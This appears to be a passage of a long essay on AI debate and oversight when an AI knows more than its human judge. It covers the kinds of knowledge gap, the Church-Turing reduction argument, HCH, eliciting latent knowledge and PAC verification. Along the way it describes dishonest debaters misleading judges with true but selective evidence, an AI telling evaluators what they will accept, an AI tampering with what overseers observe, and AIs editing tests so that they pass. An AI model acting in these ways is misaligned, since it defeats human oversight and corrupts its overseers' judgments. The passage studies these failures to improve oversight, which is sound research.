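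Every tree ends in a statement that the judge assesses directly. *Intuition* notes that judging the final statement of a debate is "by definition non-decomposable" and happens entirely inside the human. A judge's tacit skill can therefore shorten the tree. For a radiologist who reads such images reliably, "this patch is a tumour" is already a leaf.

Oversight of a claim can fail in three ways, which are easy to confuse because each can end with a wrong verdict.

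Sometimes no tree exists, or at least nobody can write one. In the mammogram example, the honest debater can only assert to the untrained judge that the patch is a tumour, and a judge who is allowed to answer "I don't know" would probably do so.

Sometimes a tree exists but is too large. The claim is still decomposable, since the definition puts no limit on size. In a debate the judge follows a single branch, so the tree's size mainly makes the task harder for the honest debater, who has to know which branch contains the flaw. *Debate update* describes an earlier hope that debate could verify even intractably large arguments. Based on experiments with human debaters, it concludes that the arguments may have to be small relative to the computation used in training.

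Sometimes a tree of manageable size exists, but the judge gets a leaf question wrong. Strictly, that tree does not decompose the claim for this judge. Unlike when no tree exists, however, the judge understands the question and believes they can answer it, so the debate finishes and nothing looks wrong. The leaf questions in *Debate update* often required fine distinctions. In one honest argument about physics, the largest disagreement at a leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which the post calls "probably unreasonable".

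Debaters can also influence a judge's answer without stating anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it. Requiring every statement to be true would not prevent this.

### Five cases

The following table applies the tests to five claims. Each row assumes a particular judge, and a different judge would often change the result.

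| Claim | Judge | What would close the gap | Gap | Tree for this judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White can force checkmate within ten moves | Knows the rules of chess | Time to try every line | Computation | Exists, but may be too long for the debaters |
| The narrator of a story is lying | Has not seen the story | The text | Information | Exists once the judge can see the relevant passages |
| The fractions have measure zero | Knows arithmetic but not the term | An explanation | Concept | Exists after the explanation; before it, the judge may get a leaf question wrong |
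| This patch is a tumour | Has never studied a mammogram | Practice with feedback | Tacit | Nobody can write one at present |
| It is wrong to break this promise | Sees nothing wrong with it | Disputed | Disputed, and perhaps none | Depends on what would make the claim true |

In the chess position, if each player has about 30 legal moves at every turn, there are around 10<sup>28</sup> possible lines. Debate reduces these to one by having one AI play White and the other play Black. After at most nineteen moves, the judge checks whether Black is in checkmate, which requires knowing only the rules of chess.

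Suppose the same judge has only one hour and no debaters. The gap is still a computation gap by definition, because more time would close it, but the judge has no more time. A strong player would see at a glance which two or three moves deserved attention, and a grandmaster might have no gap at all with the same hour. Only that skill would help the judge within the hour, and the judge could not get it from a list of maxims. So the remedy that matters in practice depends on how much time the judge has as well as on the claim.

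The hidden story seems to be the purest case of missing information. In the tasks that Kenton and colleagues built this way, debaters quote from an article and a tool confirms that each quotation appears in it. But a judge who gets the full text of a long article and only five minutes to read it may lack computation instead of information. Kenton and colleagues also used one set of very difficult questions in two versions, with and without an article that explains the answer. The judge lacked information when only the debaters had the article, but when nobody had it, the debaters' advantage came from what they already knew and how well they reasoned.

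Genuine quotations can mislead, too. In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites earlier experiments in which people played both roles. Many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that the judge might have been able to understand.

A judge who has not met the term "measure zero" cannot understand the claim about fractions. It means that, for any length ε, however small, intervals with a total length below ε can cover all the fractions. The judge may even reject the claim, guessing that it means there are hardly any fractions, because there is a fraction between any two numbers. The proof takes a few lines. We list the fractions, then cover the first with an interval of length ε/4, the second with one of length ε/8, the third with one of length ε/16, and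 so on. The lengths add up to ε/2. After this explanation, a judge who can sum the series can check the argument, provided they also accept that the fractions can be listed, which may need its own explanation.

Concepts outside mathematics are often harder to convey. *Debate update* observes that experts' concepts let them give arguments much shorter than any a layperson could follow, and that experts may trust a concept because of experience and an intuitive sense of how to use it. A definition doesn't convey that experience, so an apparent concept gap can include a tacit gap. The post suggests that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they could defend in a reasonable time using steps a layperson could verify.

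The untrained judge of the mammogram lacks several things at once. They may not know the anatomy, which is a concept gap, and they may not have the patient's earlier images, which is an information gap. An image from two years before might let even a novice see that a patch is new, which would be evidence of malignancy but not proof. A biopsy report could show whether the patch is malignant, but the judge would then be trusting a pathologist, who also relies on a trained eye. Practice would help only if the judge could eventually learn to see the pattern. If an AI has picked up a pattern too faint for human eyes, none of the four remedies would give the judge the skill to see it.

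Real tasks are likely to combine these gaps, and some experimenters now combine them on purpose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives its debaters several advantages over judges who lack expertise in the subject, on the grounds that future AIs will be ahead in logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge together. This makes the experiment more realistic but makes it harder to tell which gap the debate has closed.

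Suppose the AI says that breaking the promise would be wrong, and the judge disagrees. The disagreement may not involve a gap at all. But if the AI's conclusion follows from the judge's own principles, the judge has a computation gap, because reflection would reveal this. If the judge does not know how much someone was relying on the promise, the judge has an information gap. The judge may also lack a moral sensitivity that other people have, just as an untrained person can miss a tumour. Ryle thought moral conduct was a matter of knowing how, and rejected the idea that an ordinary virtuous person must "implicitly" know a set of rules. Dougherty argues in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How* that Ryle was interested in such ethical questions throughout his career.

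The test for a tacit gap is hard to run on moral judgment, because practice needs feedback. A biopsy can show a trainee radiologist that they were wrong about a patch, but a person training their moral judgment can compare it only with other people's judgments, and philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts. If there are none, an AI that persuades the judge has changed the judge's attitude without correcting a mistake. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), whose models were trained on mathematics, warns that tasks involving value judgments may behave differently. In the theorems that use H, H's answer about the promise counts as correct, even if H would have answered differently after thinking about it for a week.

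## Whether a knowledge gap can be reduced to a computation gap

The four gaps are distinct only if "more time" means more time to work with what the judge already has. One could argue that this restriction is artificial. A radiologist's brain and an AI's neural network both carry out computations, and a person with enough time could do the same computations with pen and paper, so the untrained judge would lack only time. If this is right, every knowledge gap is a computation gap, and the theorems about judges who lack time cover every judge.

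### The argument from the Church-Turing thesis

In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. The Church-Turing thesis holds that this machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. The *extended* Church-Turing thesis adds a limit on how much slower the machine can be than another computer. If the other computer needs n steps, the Turing machine needs at most some fixed power of n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>, which is called a polynomial slowdown. Quantum computers are probably an exception, but current AIs run on ordinary chips.

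Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving use the extended thesis in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. They are answering the complaint that some of an AI's reasoning may not break down into steps that people can judge. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Human judgment is a computation.
2. Whatever the AI is doing is also a computation, including anything we would call its intuition.
3. By the extended thesis, one kind of computer can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown.
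4. So people could reach the AI's answer in their own way, and the number of steps they need would be at most some fixed power of the number the AI took.

The argument also depends on people being general-purpose computers. This is plausible for anyone with enough paper and patience, since Turing modelled his machine on a clerk who calculates by following written rules.

In the mammogram example, the simulated neural network receives the brightness of each point in the image as a number. Its first layer multiplies these numbers by stored numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, typically replaces any negative total with zero, and passes the totals to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces a score for "tumour". A person who has never studied a mammogram could do each of these steps.

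In principle, an AI could also simulate a person. But nobody has the program that a brain runs, and Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, find it implausible that researchers could "read the code" behind human judgment. This problem doesn't affect the argument, which needs a person to simulate the AI, because the AI's program is stored in a file.

Brown-Cohen and Irving concede that their argument defeats only the strongest form of the complaint. A polynomial slowdown, such as their example of n<sup>100</sup>, could still be enormous. With that slowdown, a computation that took the AI ten steps would take people 10<sup>100</sup> steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They also imagine a task that would take people about as many steps as there are words in an AI's training data, but for which the AI has learned a shortcut that takes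 only the hundredth root of that number. For ten trillion words, the shortcut would be one or two steps long, so the exponent is clearly not an estimate. With an exponent of 2, the shortcut would take about three million steps.

However, the pen-and-paper simulation has nothing like this slowdown. Each multiplication on the chip becomes one multiplication on paper, which might take a few minutes. The concession makes more sense for a different kind of step, one that a person judges by understanding it, such as "this patch has an irregular border, and irregular borders suggest cancer". The extended thesis doesn't limit how many steps of this kind an answer needs, or even imply that enough of them exist. The phrase "human-judgeable steps" covers both kinds, and much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between them.

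### A model with two oracles

The doubly efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has a single oracle, H, which always gives an answer. To represent an AI that knows more than people do, Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle, D, which gives the answers of the AI's learned heuristics. Both oracles can now reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't, such as "Does this patch show a tumour?" when H is the untrained judge.

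The paper acknowledges that D might be so far ahead of H that H would be useless for checking it. The paper rules this out by assuming there is a program that gives the same answer as D to every question D can answer, using only ordinary calculation and questions to H. A *cost function*, c, gives the approximate number of steps the program takes for a question of a given length.

Suppose the AI's plan takes t = 1,000 steps, each step asks D a question 1,000 symbols long, and each of D's answers rests on as many human-judgeable steps as its question has symbols. If Alice replaced every answer with the steps behind it, the full record would be a million steps long. With recursion, she writes only 2,000 steps. She first writes out the 1,000 steps of the plan with D's answers, and Bob names one answer he thinks is false. She then writes out the 1,000 steps behind that answer only, and Bob names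 one of those. The judge checks that step, asking H at most one question.

Brown-Cohen and Irving extend this to a series of oracles with H at the bottom, where each oracle above H can be simulated with the help of the one below it. The debate then goes down one level at a time. With five levels, Alice would write about 5,000 steps, while the full record would have 10<sup>15</sup>.

The savings depend on the cost function. The following table shows how the first example changes if D's answers are harder to explain.

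| Cost of a question of length n | Steps behind one answer | Full record | With one level of recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| n<sup>2</sup> | 1 million | 1 billion | about 1 million |
| n<sup>3</sup> | 1 billion | 1 trillion | about 1 billion |
| n<sup>100</sup> | 10<sup>300</sup> | 10<sup>303</sup> | about 10<sup>300</sup> |

With recursion, Alice has to explain only one of D's answers, but she must explain it in full. If a single answer takes 10<sup>300</sup> steps, no debate of this kind will help. Bob also has to know which of Alice's lines is false, and he may not know this if D's answer is "I don't know".

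### The simulation needs the AI's weights

The extended thesis limits how much longer a program takes to run on a different machine, but that machine has to have the program. A neural network's program consists mostly of its weights. If there are a trillion of them, a person reading one per second would need about 31,700 years to read them all, not counting the time to do any of the arithmetic.

The judge could not work out the weights by thinking, either. Developers find them by training the network on many images whose true diagnosis they know. The network guesses each diagnosis, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The weights therefore depend on which patients turned out to have cancer. Two worlds could contain exactly the same mammograms but differ in which patterns indicate cancer. A judge who had the images without the diagnoses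 could not work out which world they were in, however long they thought.

The two-oracle model obscures this difficulty because its cost function counts the steps the simulating program takes, but not the program's length or how anyone obtained it. A program with a trillion weights built into it could therefore have a low cost.

One reply is that the judge doesn't need to read all the weights. Alice can publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole file, similar to the one in Chen, Kalai and Xi's method. If Bob disputes one multiplication, the judge needs only the numbers that go into it, and a computer can check a single weight against the fingerprint in about 40 short calculations, even if there are a trillion weights. A judge with no medical training could therefore settle a dispute about what the network outputs by checking one multiplication.

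A deeper reply is that the weights are themselves the result of a computation. If the judge had all the images, all the diagnoses and unlimited time, they could do the training by hand. A tacit gap would then combine an information gap with a computation gap. This seems right, but it abandons the original claim that the judge lacks only time, because someone has to supply the diagnoses. Also, after centuries of arithmetic, the judge would have a long list of numbers and a procedure for using it, but mammograms would still look meaningless to them.

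In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a knowledge gap that remains even when computation is unlimited. They imagine a drone with a camera and a laser scanner that send data to both an AI and a person. The person sees the same clouds of laser points as the AI but can't interpret them, so the AI may be much better at guessing the shapes of nearby objects. Friedl and colleagues assume that everyone makes the best possible use of their own model of the world, which rules out differences in computing power. The AI still has an advantage because its model is better. In practice, a person who can't read the points might also benefit from more time, but the example shows that the same data and unlimited time to think don't guarantee equal knowledge.

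### What a simulation proves

The debate was about whether the patch is a tumour. By simulating the network, a judge can be sure of what it outputs, but that was never in doubt, and the judge could have found it out by running the network.

Suppose most of the cancer patients in the training data came from one hospital, whose scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image. The network may have learned to recognise the mark. If it outputs "tumour" for a healthy patient from the same hospital, its answer is wrong even though every multiplication is correct. Alice could defend every line of the calculation, Bob would find nothing to object to, and the judge would accept a false diagnosis.

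The claim "the network outputs 'tumour'" is decomposable for the untrained judge, but "this patch is a tumour" is a different claim. To infer the second from the first, the judge needs to know that the network is usually right about images like this one. They could compare its past answers with biopsy results, but that would be evidence from outside the simulation.

In the two-oracle model, the simulating program gives the same answer as D to every question, so it also reproduces D's mistakes. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe D as knowing the answers it gives. If it does, reproducing D's answer is as good as finding the correct one. But this assumes that the AI is right, which oversight is supposed to establish.

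The AI might also know the truth and say something else. Friedl and colleagues consider an AI that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. The developers can check its answers about these measurements, but they have no instrument to tell them whether the sun was shining. Training could have produced an honest AI, which reports what it believes about the sunshine, or one that gives whatever answer the developers would mark as correct. The two AIs give different answers only to questions that the developers would get wrong. As long as the developers' marking is accurate, both earn the same rewards, so training does not favor the honest one.

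Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that depends only on an AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Such a method could still produce one, and the theorem does not cover methods that look inside the AI. Still, it shows why a perfect simulation isn't enough. If the AI has learned to say what its evaluators would accept, a judge who simulated it step by step would get the same misleading answer.

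A defender of the reduction can reply that the simulating program could be a chain of reasons, each of which H finds sound, rather than a series of arithmetic steps. A person who went through the whole chain would then endorse the conclusion, which is what makes a conclusion right in the theorems about H. This would establish more than what the network outputs, but the Church-Turing thesis no longer guarantees that such a program exists.

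### Does the assumption about cost beg the question?

A simulating program made of arithmetic certainly exists, but it proves only what D outputs. To prove what the judge wants to know, the program would have to be a chain of reasons that people can assess, and someone who believes that the AI has knowledge it can't put into words will deny that such a chain exists. Brown-Cohen and Irving intend this second kind of program, since they say the assumption means that any question to D breaks down into "human interpretable steps". So they assume that a knowledge gap can be reduced to a computation gap, and the Church-Turing argument doesn't justify that assumption.

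Other work on oversight relies on similar assumptions. Paul Christiano, who with Irving and Amodei proposed debate, lists what breaking questions into parts safely would require in his post *universality and security amplification*. One requirement is an argument that every question above some basic level of complexity breaks down into strictly simpler ones. The October 2026 theorem of Li and colleagues guarantees that the honest debater wins if a suitable tree of claims exists. Each claim at the bottom of the tree must be one that a single question to H can settle. The theorem doesn't establish which real claims have such a tree.

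The best defence of the assumption is that theorems need assumptions, and this one is useful even if it is too generous. Brown-Cohen and Irving used it mainly to show that recursive debate can fail. They found that the natural protocol breaks down even when every answer D gives has an explanation in human terms, and such a favourable assumption makes this result stronger. The model also turns a vague disagreement about intuition into a question about how long explanations have to be. For any particular skill, researchers could try to explain one of the AI's answers and measure the length.

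*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center, gives a reason to expect long explanations. It compares gradient descent, which changes a network's weights in whatever way improves its predictions, with science, in which people change their picture of the world in ways they understand, by considering arguments and running experiments. The report argues that there is no particular reason to expect both methods to acquire the same knowledge with the same effort, and sums up the worry as "gradient descent is more efficient than science".

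Its example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a model to explain why a particular protein folds as it does would plausibly cost much more than training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold that only made predictions. Biologists might end up with networks they knew nothing about except that their predictions were excellent. An explanation might still exist, but a developer who insisted on it would spend much more than a competitor who didn't.

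The same report also gives a reason to hope that understanding a model someone already has takes much less work than discovering it. Suppose that aliens were simulating our universe and handed us the program. Humanity might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover its rules unaided. But if we could run it and watch ourselves walking around in it while looking at the code, we might work out in just a few years which parts of the code correspond to which familiar things. Both examples are thought experiments, and neither gives an actual value for the cost function.

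### Copies of one person

Christiano's HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is a way to ask what a person could do with more time but no more knowledge. In the original definition, given in the post *Epistemology of HCH*, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question as Hugh would if he had the same machine. The machine amounts to a supply of copies of Hugh, each of whom can consult further copies but knows only what Hugh knows. If a large enough HCH could match any AI, Hugh's disadvantage relative to an AI would be a lack of time.

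In one sense, HCH can do this. If each copy did a single multiplication, HCH could run any neural network whose weights Hugh had. But Hugh would learn only what the network outputs, as with the pen-and-paper simulation. Proving anything stronger is also hard, because HCH includes a real person. According to *Epistemology of HCH*, researchers can analyse HCH mathematically if they replace Hugh with a Turing machine or an oracle. But the properties they then have to assume, such as that Hugh is "reasonable", are probably as hard to define as good judgment itself.

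Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* asks for more than simulation. It compares a system that answers questions, A, with some other computation, C. First it attributes beliefs to C in any reasonable way. If a chess program plays a certain move, for example, we might assume that it is trying to win, and infer that it believes the move leads to a good position. A then *epistemically dominates* C if we would go with A's beliefs whatever we learned about C's:

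E[X | Φ] = E[E<sub>A</sub>[X] | Φ]

Here X is any quantity, E is our expectation, E<sub>A</sub>[X] is A's estimate of X, and Φ is any information about what A and C believe. Suppose A estimates a 20% chance that the patch is a tumour, and we learn that C's behaviour implies a 90% chance. If A dominates C, our estimate is still 20%, because we trust A to have already accounted for anything useful that C knows.

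A system is *ascription universal* if, given enough resources, it dominates every computation. Christiano wanted such a system to need only slightly more resources than the computation it dominates. In a comment, he suggests that one version of HCH might dominate another whose budget is smaller by some constant factor. This standard is far more demanding than the Church-Turing argument, which would allow the budget to grow from a thousand steps to a million or a billion.

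The human's knowledge still matters under this definition. A universal system has to know everything that the person assessing it knows, because otherwise that person would sometimes disagree with it and be right. *Towards formalizing universality* gives the example of a debate that Alice judges. The debate cannot be universal from someone else's point of view unless that person believes Alice knows everything they know. So an HCH made of copies of the untrained judge could not be universal from a radiologist's point of view.

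Breaking up questions can also prevent the human from using knowledge they have. Christiano would give each copy of the human only small inputs, partly because people may behave badly when given very complicated ones. But he notes that people can use some of their know-how only on large inputs. Radiologists who detect cancer in half a second seem to rely partly on how the whole image looks. If a thousand copies of a radiologist each saw a few square millimetres, they might collectively miss a tumour that the original would have seen.

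*Towards formalizing universality* makes its most confident claims about skills that resemble explicit reasoning. Suppose an AI has learned rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying" and draws conclusions from them. If HCH can see the training data, it can calculate how well the rules fit, conclude that they are probably true, and make the same deductions. HCH needs the data as well as time to do this, so even here Hugh gets information he didn't start with.

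Methods are harder to handle when no one can state why they work. The post describes an artificial forecasting method that fills in a large table of numbers under various constraints and reads off one entry as its forecast. An argument for why the method should work exists, but according to the post, finding it may be much harder than finding the method, and a version people could understand might be much longer than the method itself. Christiano doesn't expect every good method to have such an argument. He suggests a universal system would instead have to learn from the method's success that it works. It is fairly easy to learn that the forecasts are good, but much harder to work out what the rest of the table means and whether to believe it.

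### The dispute over Ramanujan

Ramanujan is a natural test case because even he couldn't explain where his results came from. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* imagines an AI that proves theorems by reasoning as he did. He compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of them new, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them correct. The post accepts that explicit steps are enough to check such results but doubts that they could reproduce the intuitions behind them, because no mathematician after him seems to have reasoned in the same way.

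That would be a problem if HCH had to reproduce the intuitions to dominate the AI. The author believed it did, but acknowledged that this might be a misunderstanding. A commenter agreed with the author, guessing that HCH would have to analyze the theorem prover to work out why its method succeeds, and then reason in the same way. This might require a new theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The commenter saw no reason to think that HCH could do all this quickly. The computation needed might grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the original computation.

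The extended Church-Turing thesis doesn't contradict the commenter's point, which was about the effort needed to understand the theorem prover, because the thesis limits the computation needed to run it. The commenter also pointed out that if the overseer understood everything a network was doing at every stage of training, gradient descent would amount to programming the network by hand through many small changes, and there might be more efficient ways to write a program.

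On the other hand, HCH may not need to understand how the AI works if it only has to judge the AI's theorems. It could ignore the AI's intuition, wait for a proof and check it. HCH would need to understand more only if the AI knew things without being able to prove them, such as which unproved conjectures are likely to be true. Nobody has built a full HCH, so the dispute rests on intuitions about what a very large number of ordinary reasoners could achieve.

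### Finding an answer and justifying it

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, which is how someone came to think of an idea, from the context of justification, which is why anyone should believe it. An idea that came from a dream can still have a valid proof. Ramanujan credited a family goddess with his insights, and mathematicians who didn't share his beliefs could still check his formulas.

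With AI-written proofs, checking a proof can be completely separate from knowing how it was found. According to Aaronson, the proofs of VP ≠ VNP from November 2026 come with versions for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they wanted, but they don't need to follow the proof or know how the AI found it. Even if the AI relied on an intuition that no human shares, the theorem would be no less certain. *Towards formalizing universality* makes a similar point about an automated mathematician whose proofs have to pass a checker. Christiano would trust it because of the checker, not its past successes, and he was much more worried about opaque methods that "just work".

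A judge may still be able to oversee an AI that has better intuition. If a claim has a short certificate that the judge can check, the judge can ignore the AI's intuition. In complexity theory, such claims resemble problems in NP.

Most judgments have no such certificate. Li and colleagues observe that much recent progress in AI has come from tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with numerical answers, formal proofs and code that has to pass tests. They contrast these with social science research projects, in which an AI has to make many choices that have more than one plausible answer and respect requirements that nobody wrote down. For example, it should not calculate hundreds of statistics about different groups and then pretend it had always meant to study the most surprising one. No program can certify that the result is good research. Even code has this problem,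 because AIs often find ways to cheat, such as editing the tests so that they always pass.

Mathematicians also make judgments that have no certificates. A mathematician who spends a year on one approach instead of another is relying on a sense of which is more promising. An AI with a much better sense of this could prove its theorems, but it could not prove that its advice about which approach to pursue was right.

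Sometimes an outcome can replace a proof. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis without anyone explaining how the AI reached it, although the result comes later and only if someone orders the test. Checking outcomes works less well if the AI can affect what people observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses as its main example an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The report describes a hypothetical attack that uses a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory, under conditions that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the physics. The AI might know that the diamond was gone while the people watching still saw it in the vault.

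## Formal results for judges who lack data

A judge who checks every multiplication in a neural network that diagnoses cancer learns what the network outputs, but not whether the patient has cancer. Some theorems address the second kind of question, assuming that the judge has enough time but too little data and that the prover has more data.

### Checking a rule that someone else learned

In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues imagine a client who pays a company to train a model and wants to know whether the model is good. The company could use cryptography to prove that it ran the training program as promised, but the model could still be bad because the company used skewed data or the training went badly.

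They call their framework *PAC verification*, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how much data a learner needs. Each case, such as a mammogram, has a label, such as the result of a biopsy. Cases arrive at random from a population that the judge knows little about. A *hypothesis* is a rule for predicting the label, and its *loss*, L(h), is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. In the simplest version, the prover proposes a hypothesis h from an agreed class of rules, H. The judge has a small random sample of labelled cases and should accept h only if

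L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

Here L(H) is the lowest loss that any rule in the class can achieve, and ε is a small margin. As in any interactive proof, the method must be complete and sound. The guarantee is about the population, so it protects against a network that has only learned to recognise one hospital's scanner, but the judge's sample must come from the patients whom the network will diagnose.

The number of labelled cases a learner needs is roughly proportional to the *VC dimension* of the class, d, which is the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For a complicated class, d can be enormous.

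If everyone knows that the class contains a perfect rule, verification takes much less data, because the judge only has to test the proposed rule. With 1,000 biopsied images, a judge can estimate a network's error rate to within about three percentage points, however many weights the network has.

Usually no rule is perfect, so a rule with a loss of 15% might be the best in its class or a very poor one. Testing the rule doesn't reveal which, so the prover also has to convince the judge that no other rule in the class would do much better.

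Sometimes there is a short proof that every rule has at least a certain loss. Suppose each rule diagnoses an illness from one blood measurement by calling everyone above some threshold ill. The prover says that 10% of the population are ill and have a measurement below 40, and that another 10% are healthy and have a measurement above 60. If both figures are right, every threshold has a loss of at least 10%, because a threshold of 40 or more misses everyone in the first group and a lower one calls everyone in the second group ill. The judge can check both percentages with a modest random sample.

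Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules that join d thresholds end to end. The prover supplies d proofs, and the judge can check them all together with about √d labelled cases. Learning the rule takes about d. If d is a million, the judge needs around 1,000 cases instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the guarantee is weaker, because the accepted rule's loss can be up to twice the lowest possible, plus ε.

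The judge can also manage with a worse kind of data than the prover has. For a broad class that includes decision trees, the prover can look up the label of any case, while the judge gets only random cases with their labels. Researchers widely believe that learning this class from random cases alone is infeasible. The judge therefore asks the prover to look up particular cases and hides among them some whose labels the judge already knows. A prover who lies often enough to matter will probably mislabel one of those known cases.

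### How much a prover can save

The savings have a limit. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that if there may be no perfect rule, the judge needs at least on the order of √d labelled cases, whatever the class. The judge has to distinguish a world where the labels follow some rule in the class from one where they are coin flips. This is possible only when the same case turns up twice, because coin flips will sometimes give it two different labels. With d equally common cases, a repeat takes about √d draws, for the same reason that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including a shared birthday.

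Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class of rules for which a judge needs about as many cases to verify a prover's answer as to learn without a prover. In the situation that makes verification hard, the correct label is always 1, and every rule in the class wrongly labels exactly half of the possible cases 0. The best rule is the one whose errors fall on the rarest cases, so the judge has to find out which cases are rare.

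*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification is closely related to testing whether data match a stated distribution. Provers can save judges a similar amount of data on claims about distributions. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) describes results by Herman and Rothblum for data with N possible values. A judge needs roughly N samples to estimate alone how many of the values occur, but only about √N to check an untrusted prover's figure.

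The number of samples a judge needs also depends on whether the prover has to prove a claim or refute it. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, consider data with k possible values. A judge needs on the order of √k samples to be convinced that all the values are equally common, even with several provers. This is because an honest prover would only describe a distribution the judge already knows, so the judge could work out the prover's answers alone. But the judge needs only a constant number of samples, however large k is, to be convinced that the values are far from equally common.

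A judge can use a blind test to learn that two distributions differ without learning to see the difference. The judge secretly flips a coin to decide whether to show the prover a real sample or one from a distribution where every value is equally common, then asks which it is. A prover who knows the data will nearly always be right if the distributions are very different, but no prover can do much better than guess if they are almost the same. A few dozen rounds are enough to tell these cases apart. An AI could prove in the same way that mammograms from two groups of patients differ, even if an untrained judge sees no difference, but this would not prove that either group has cancer.

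### One experiment instead of thousands

A second prover can reduce the judge's need for data much further. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a researcher choosing between two protein-prediction models like AlphaFold. Checking a single prediction requires synthesising the proteins, purifying them and imaging them with an electron microscope. Two AIs offer to help, and the researcher knows that one is honest but not which one.

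In the simplest protocol, the researcher picks proteins at random and asks both AIs to report each model's prediction and the true experimental result for every protein. If the AIs disagree, the researcher checks one of the disagreements, by running an experiment if necessary, and then uses all the figures from the AI that was right. To compare the models' error rates to within about one percentage point, the researcher would need roughly 10,000 proteins but at most one experiment. The honest AI must already know the other results or be able to get them.

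Canetti and colleagues also give a protocol for cases where both models have such low error rates that a random sample of ordinary size might contain no errors. It narrows a dispute about a total by repeatedly halving it, as in the debate about prime numbers. The judge still needs only one experiment, but the AIs may need an exponential amount of computation.

These savings depend on the judge being able to choose which experiment to run. A judge who can only draw random labelled cases needs at least 1/η of them, where η is the permitted error, so an error of one in 10,000 requires at least 10,000 cases. If a dishonest AI claims that the worse model is perfect, the honest AI can point to a protein for which that model fails, but a judge who cannot test that protein has only the two AIs' conflicting claims as evidence.

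### Debates about features the judge cannot see

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a judge who cannot see the world directly. The world is a list of *features*, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is about some function of them. Both debaters see every feature. Each gives an answer, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, for N turns each. The judge updates an estimate after each revelation and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the final estimate. Kovařík and Carey assume that the debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it.

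If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal them all, so debaters who play optimally will give the true answer. With one more relevant feature, the judge's final estimate can be as wrong as possible.

For example, suppose a lamp is lit only if all of 20 switches are on. The judge can see neither the lamp nor the switches, but knows that each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Each debater has ten turns. If any switch is off, the debater who says the lamp is dark reveals that switch, and the judge knows from that one revelation that the lamp is dark.

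Now suppose all 20 switches are on. The honest debater reveals ten of them. The dishonest debater spends every turn on other switches in the building that don't affect the lamp. The judge calculates that the ten remaining switches are all on with probability 1/2<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%, so the judge is almost certain that the lamp is dark and rewards the dishonest debater. Neither debater has said anything false, and the judge's arithmetic is correct.

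The order of speaking can also decide the result. Suppose the lamp is lit when an odd number of the 20 switches are on, and the judge knows that each switch has only a 1% chance of being on, but all 20 are on. Each time a debater reveals a switch, the judge changes its answer and is more than 80% confident in the new one, because it expects the remaining switches to be off. Whoever speaks last can win by revealing another switch if the judge favours the other side, or something irrelevant if not. Kovařík and Carey suggest a warning sign based on this: if reversing the order of the arguments greatly changes the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

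A dishonest debater can also stall by raising problems that the other side has to explain away. Each explanation can take several turns, and the judge may run out of patience before the other side finishes.

Kovařík and Carey's judge lacks information, but starts with the correct probability of every possible world and can update these probabilities correctly. Kovařík and Carey leave judges who start with the wrong probabilities to future work.

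### What a judge can infer from silence

In the lamp debate, Kovařík and Carey's judge treats each revelation as if the debaters had not chosen it strategically. A more suspicious judge would notice that the debater who says the lamp is dark never revealed a switch that was off. That debater would have revealed one immediately if it existed, so the judge could have concluded after their first turn that the lamp is lit.

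Economists have studied what buyers infer when sellers withhold evidence. A used-car seller can prove low mileage by showing the service record. If the seller doesn't, a buyer who knows such records exist will assume the mileage is high. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask when competition between parties who can provide verifiable information will bring out everything relevant. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. Competition is generally not enough if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or badly informed.

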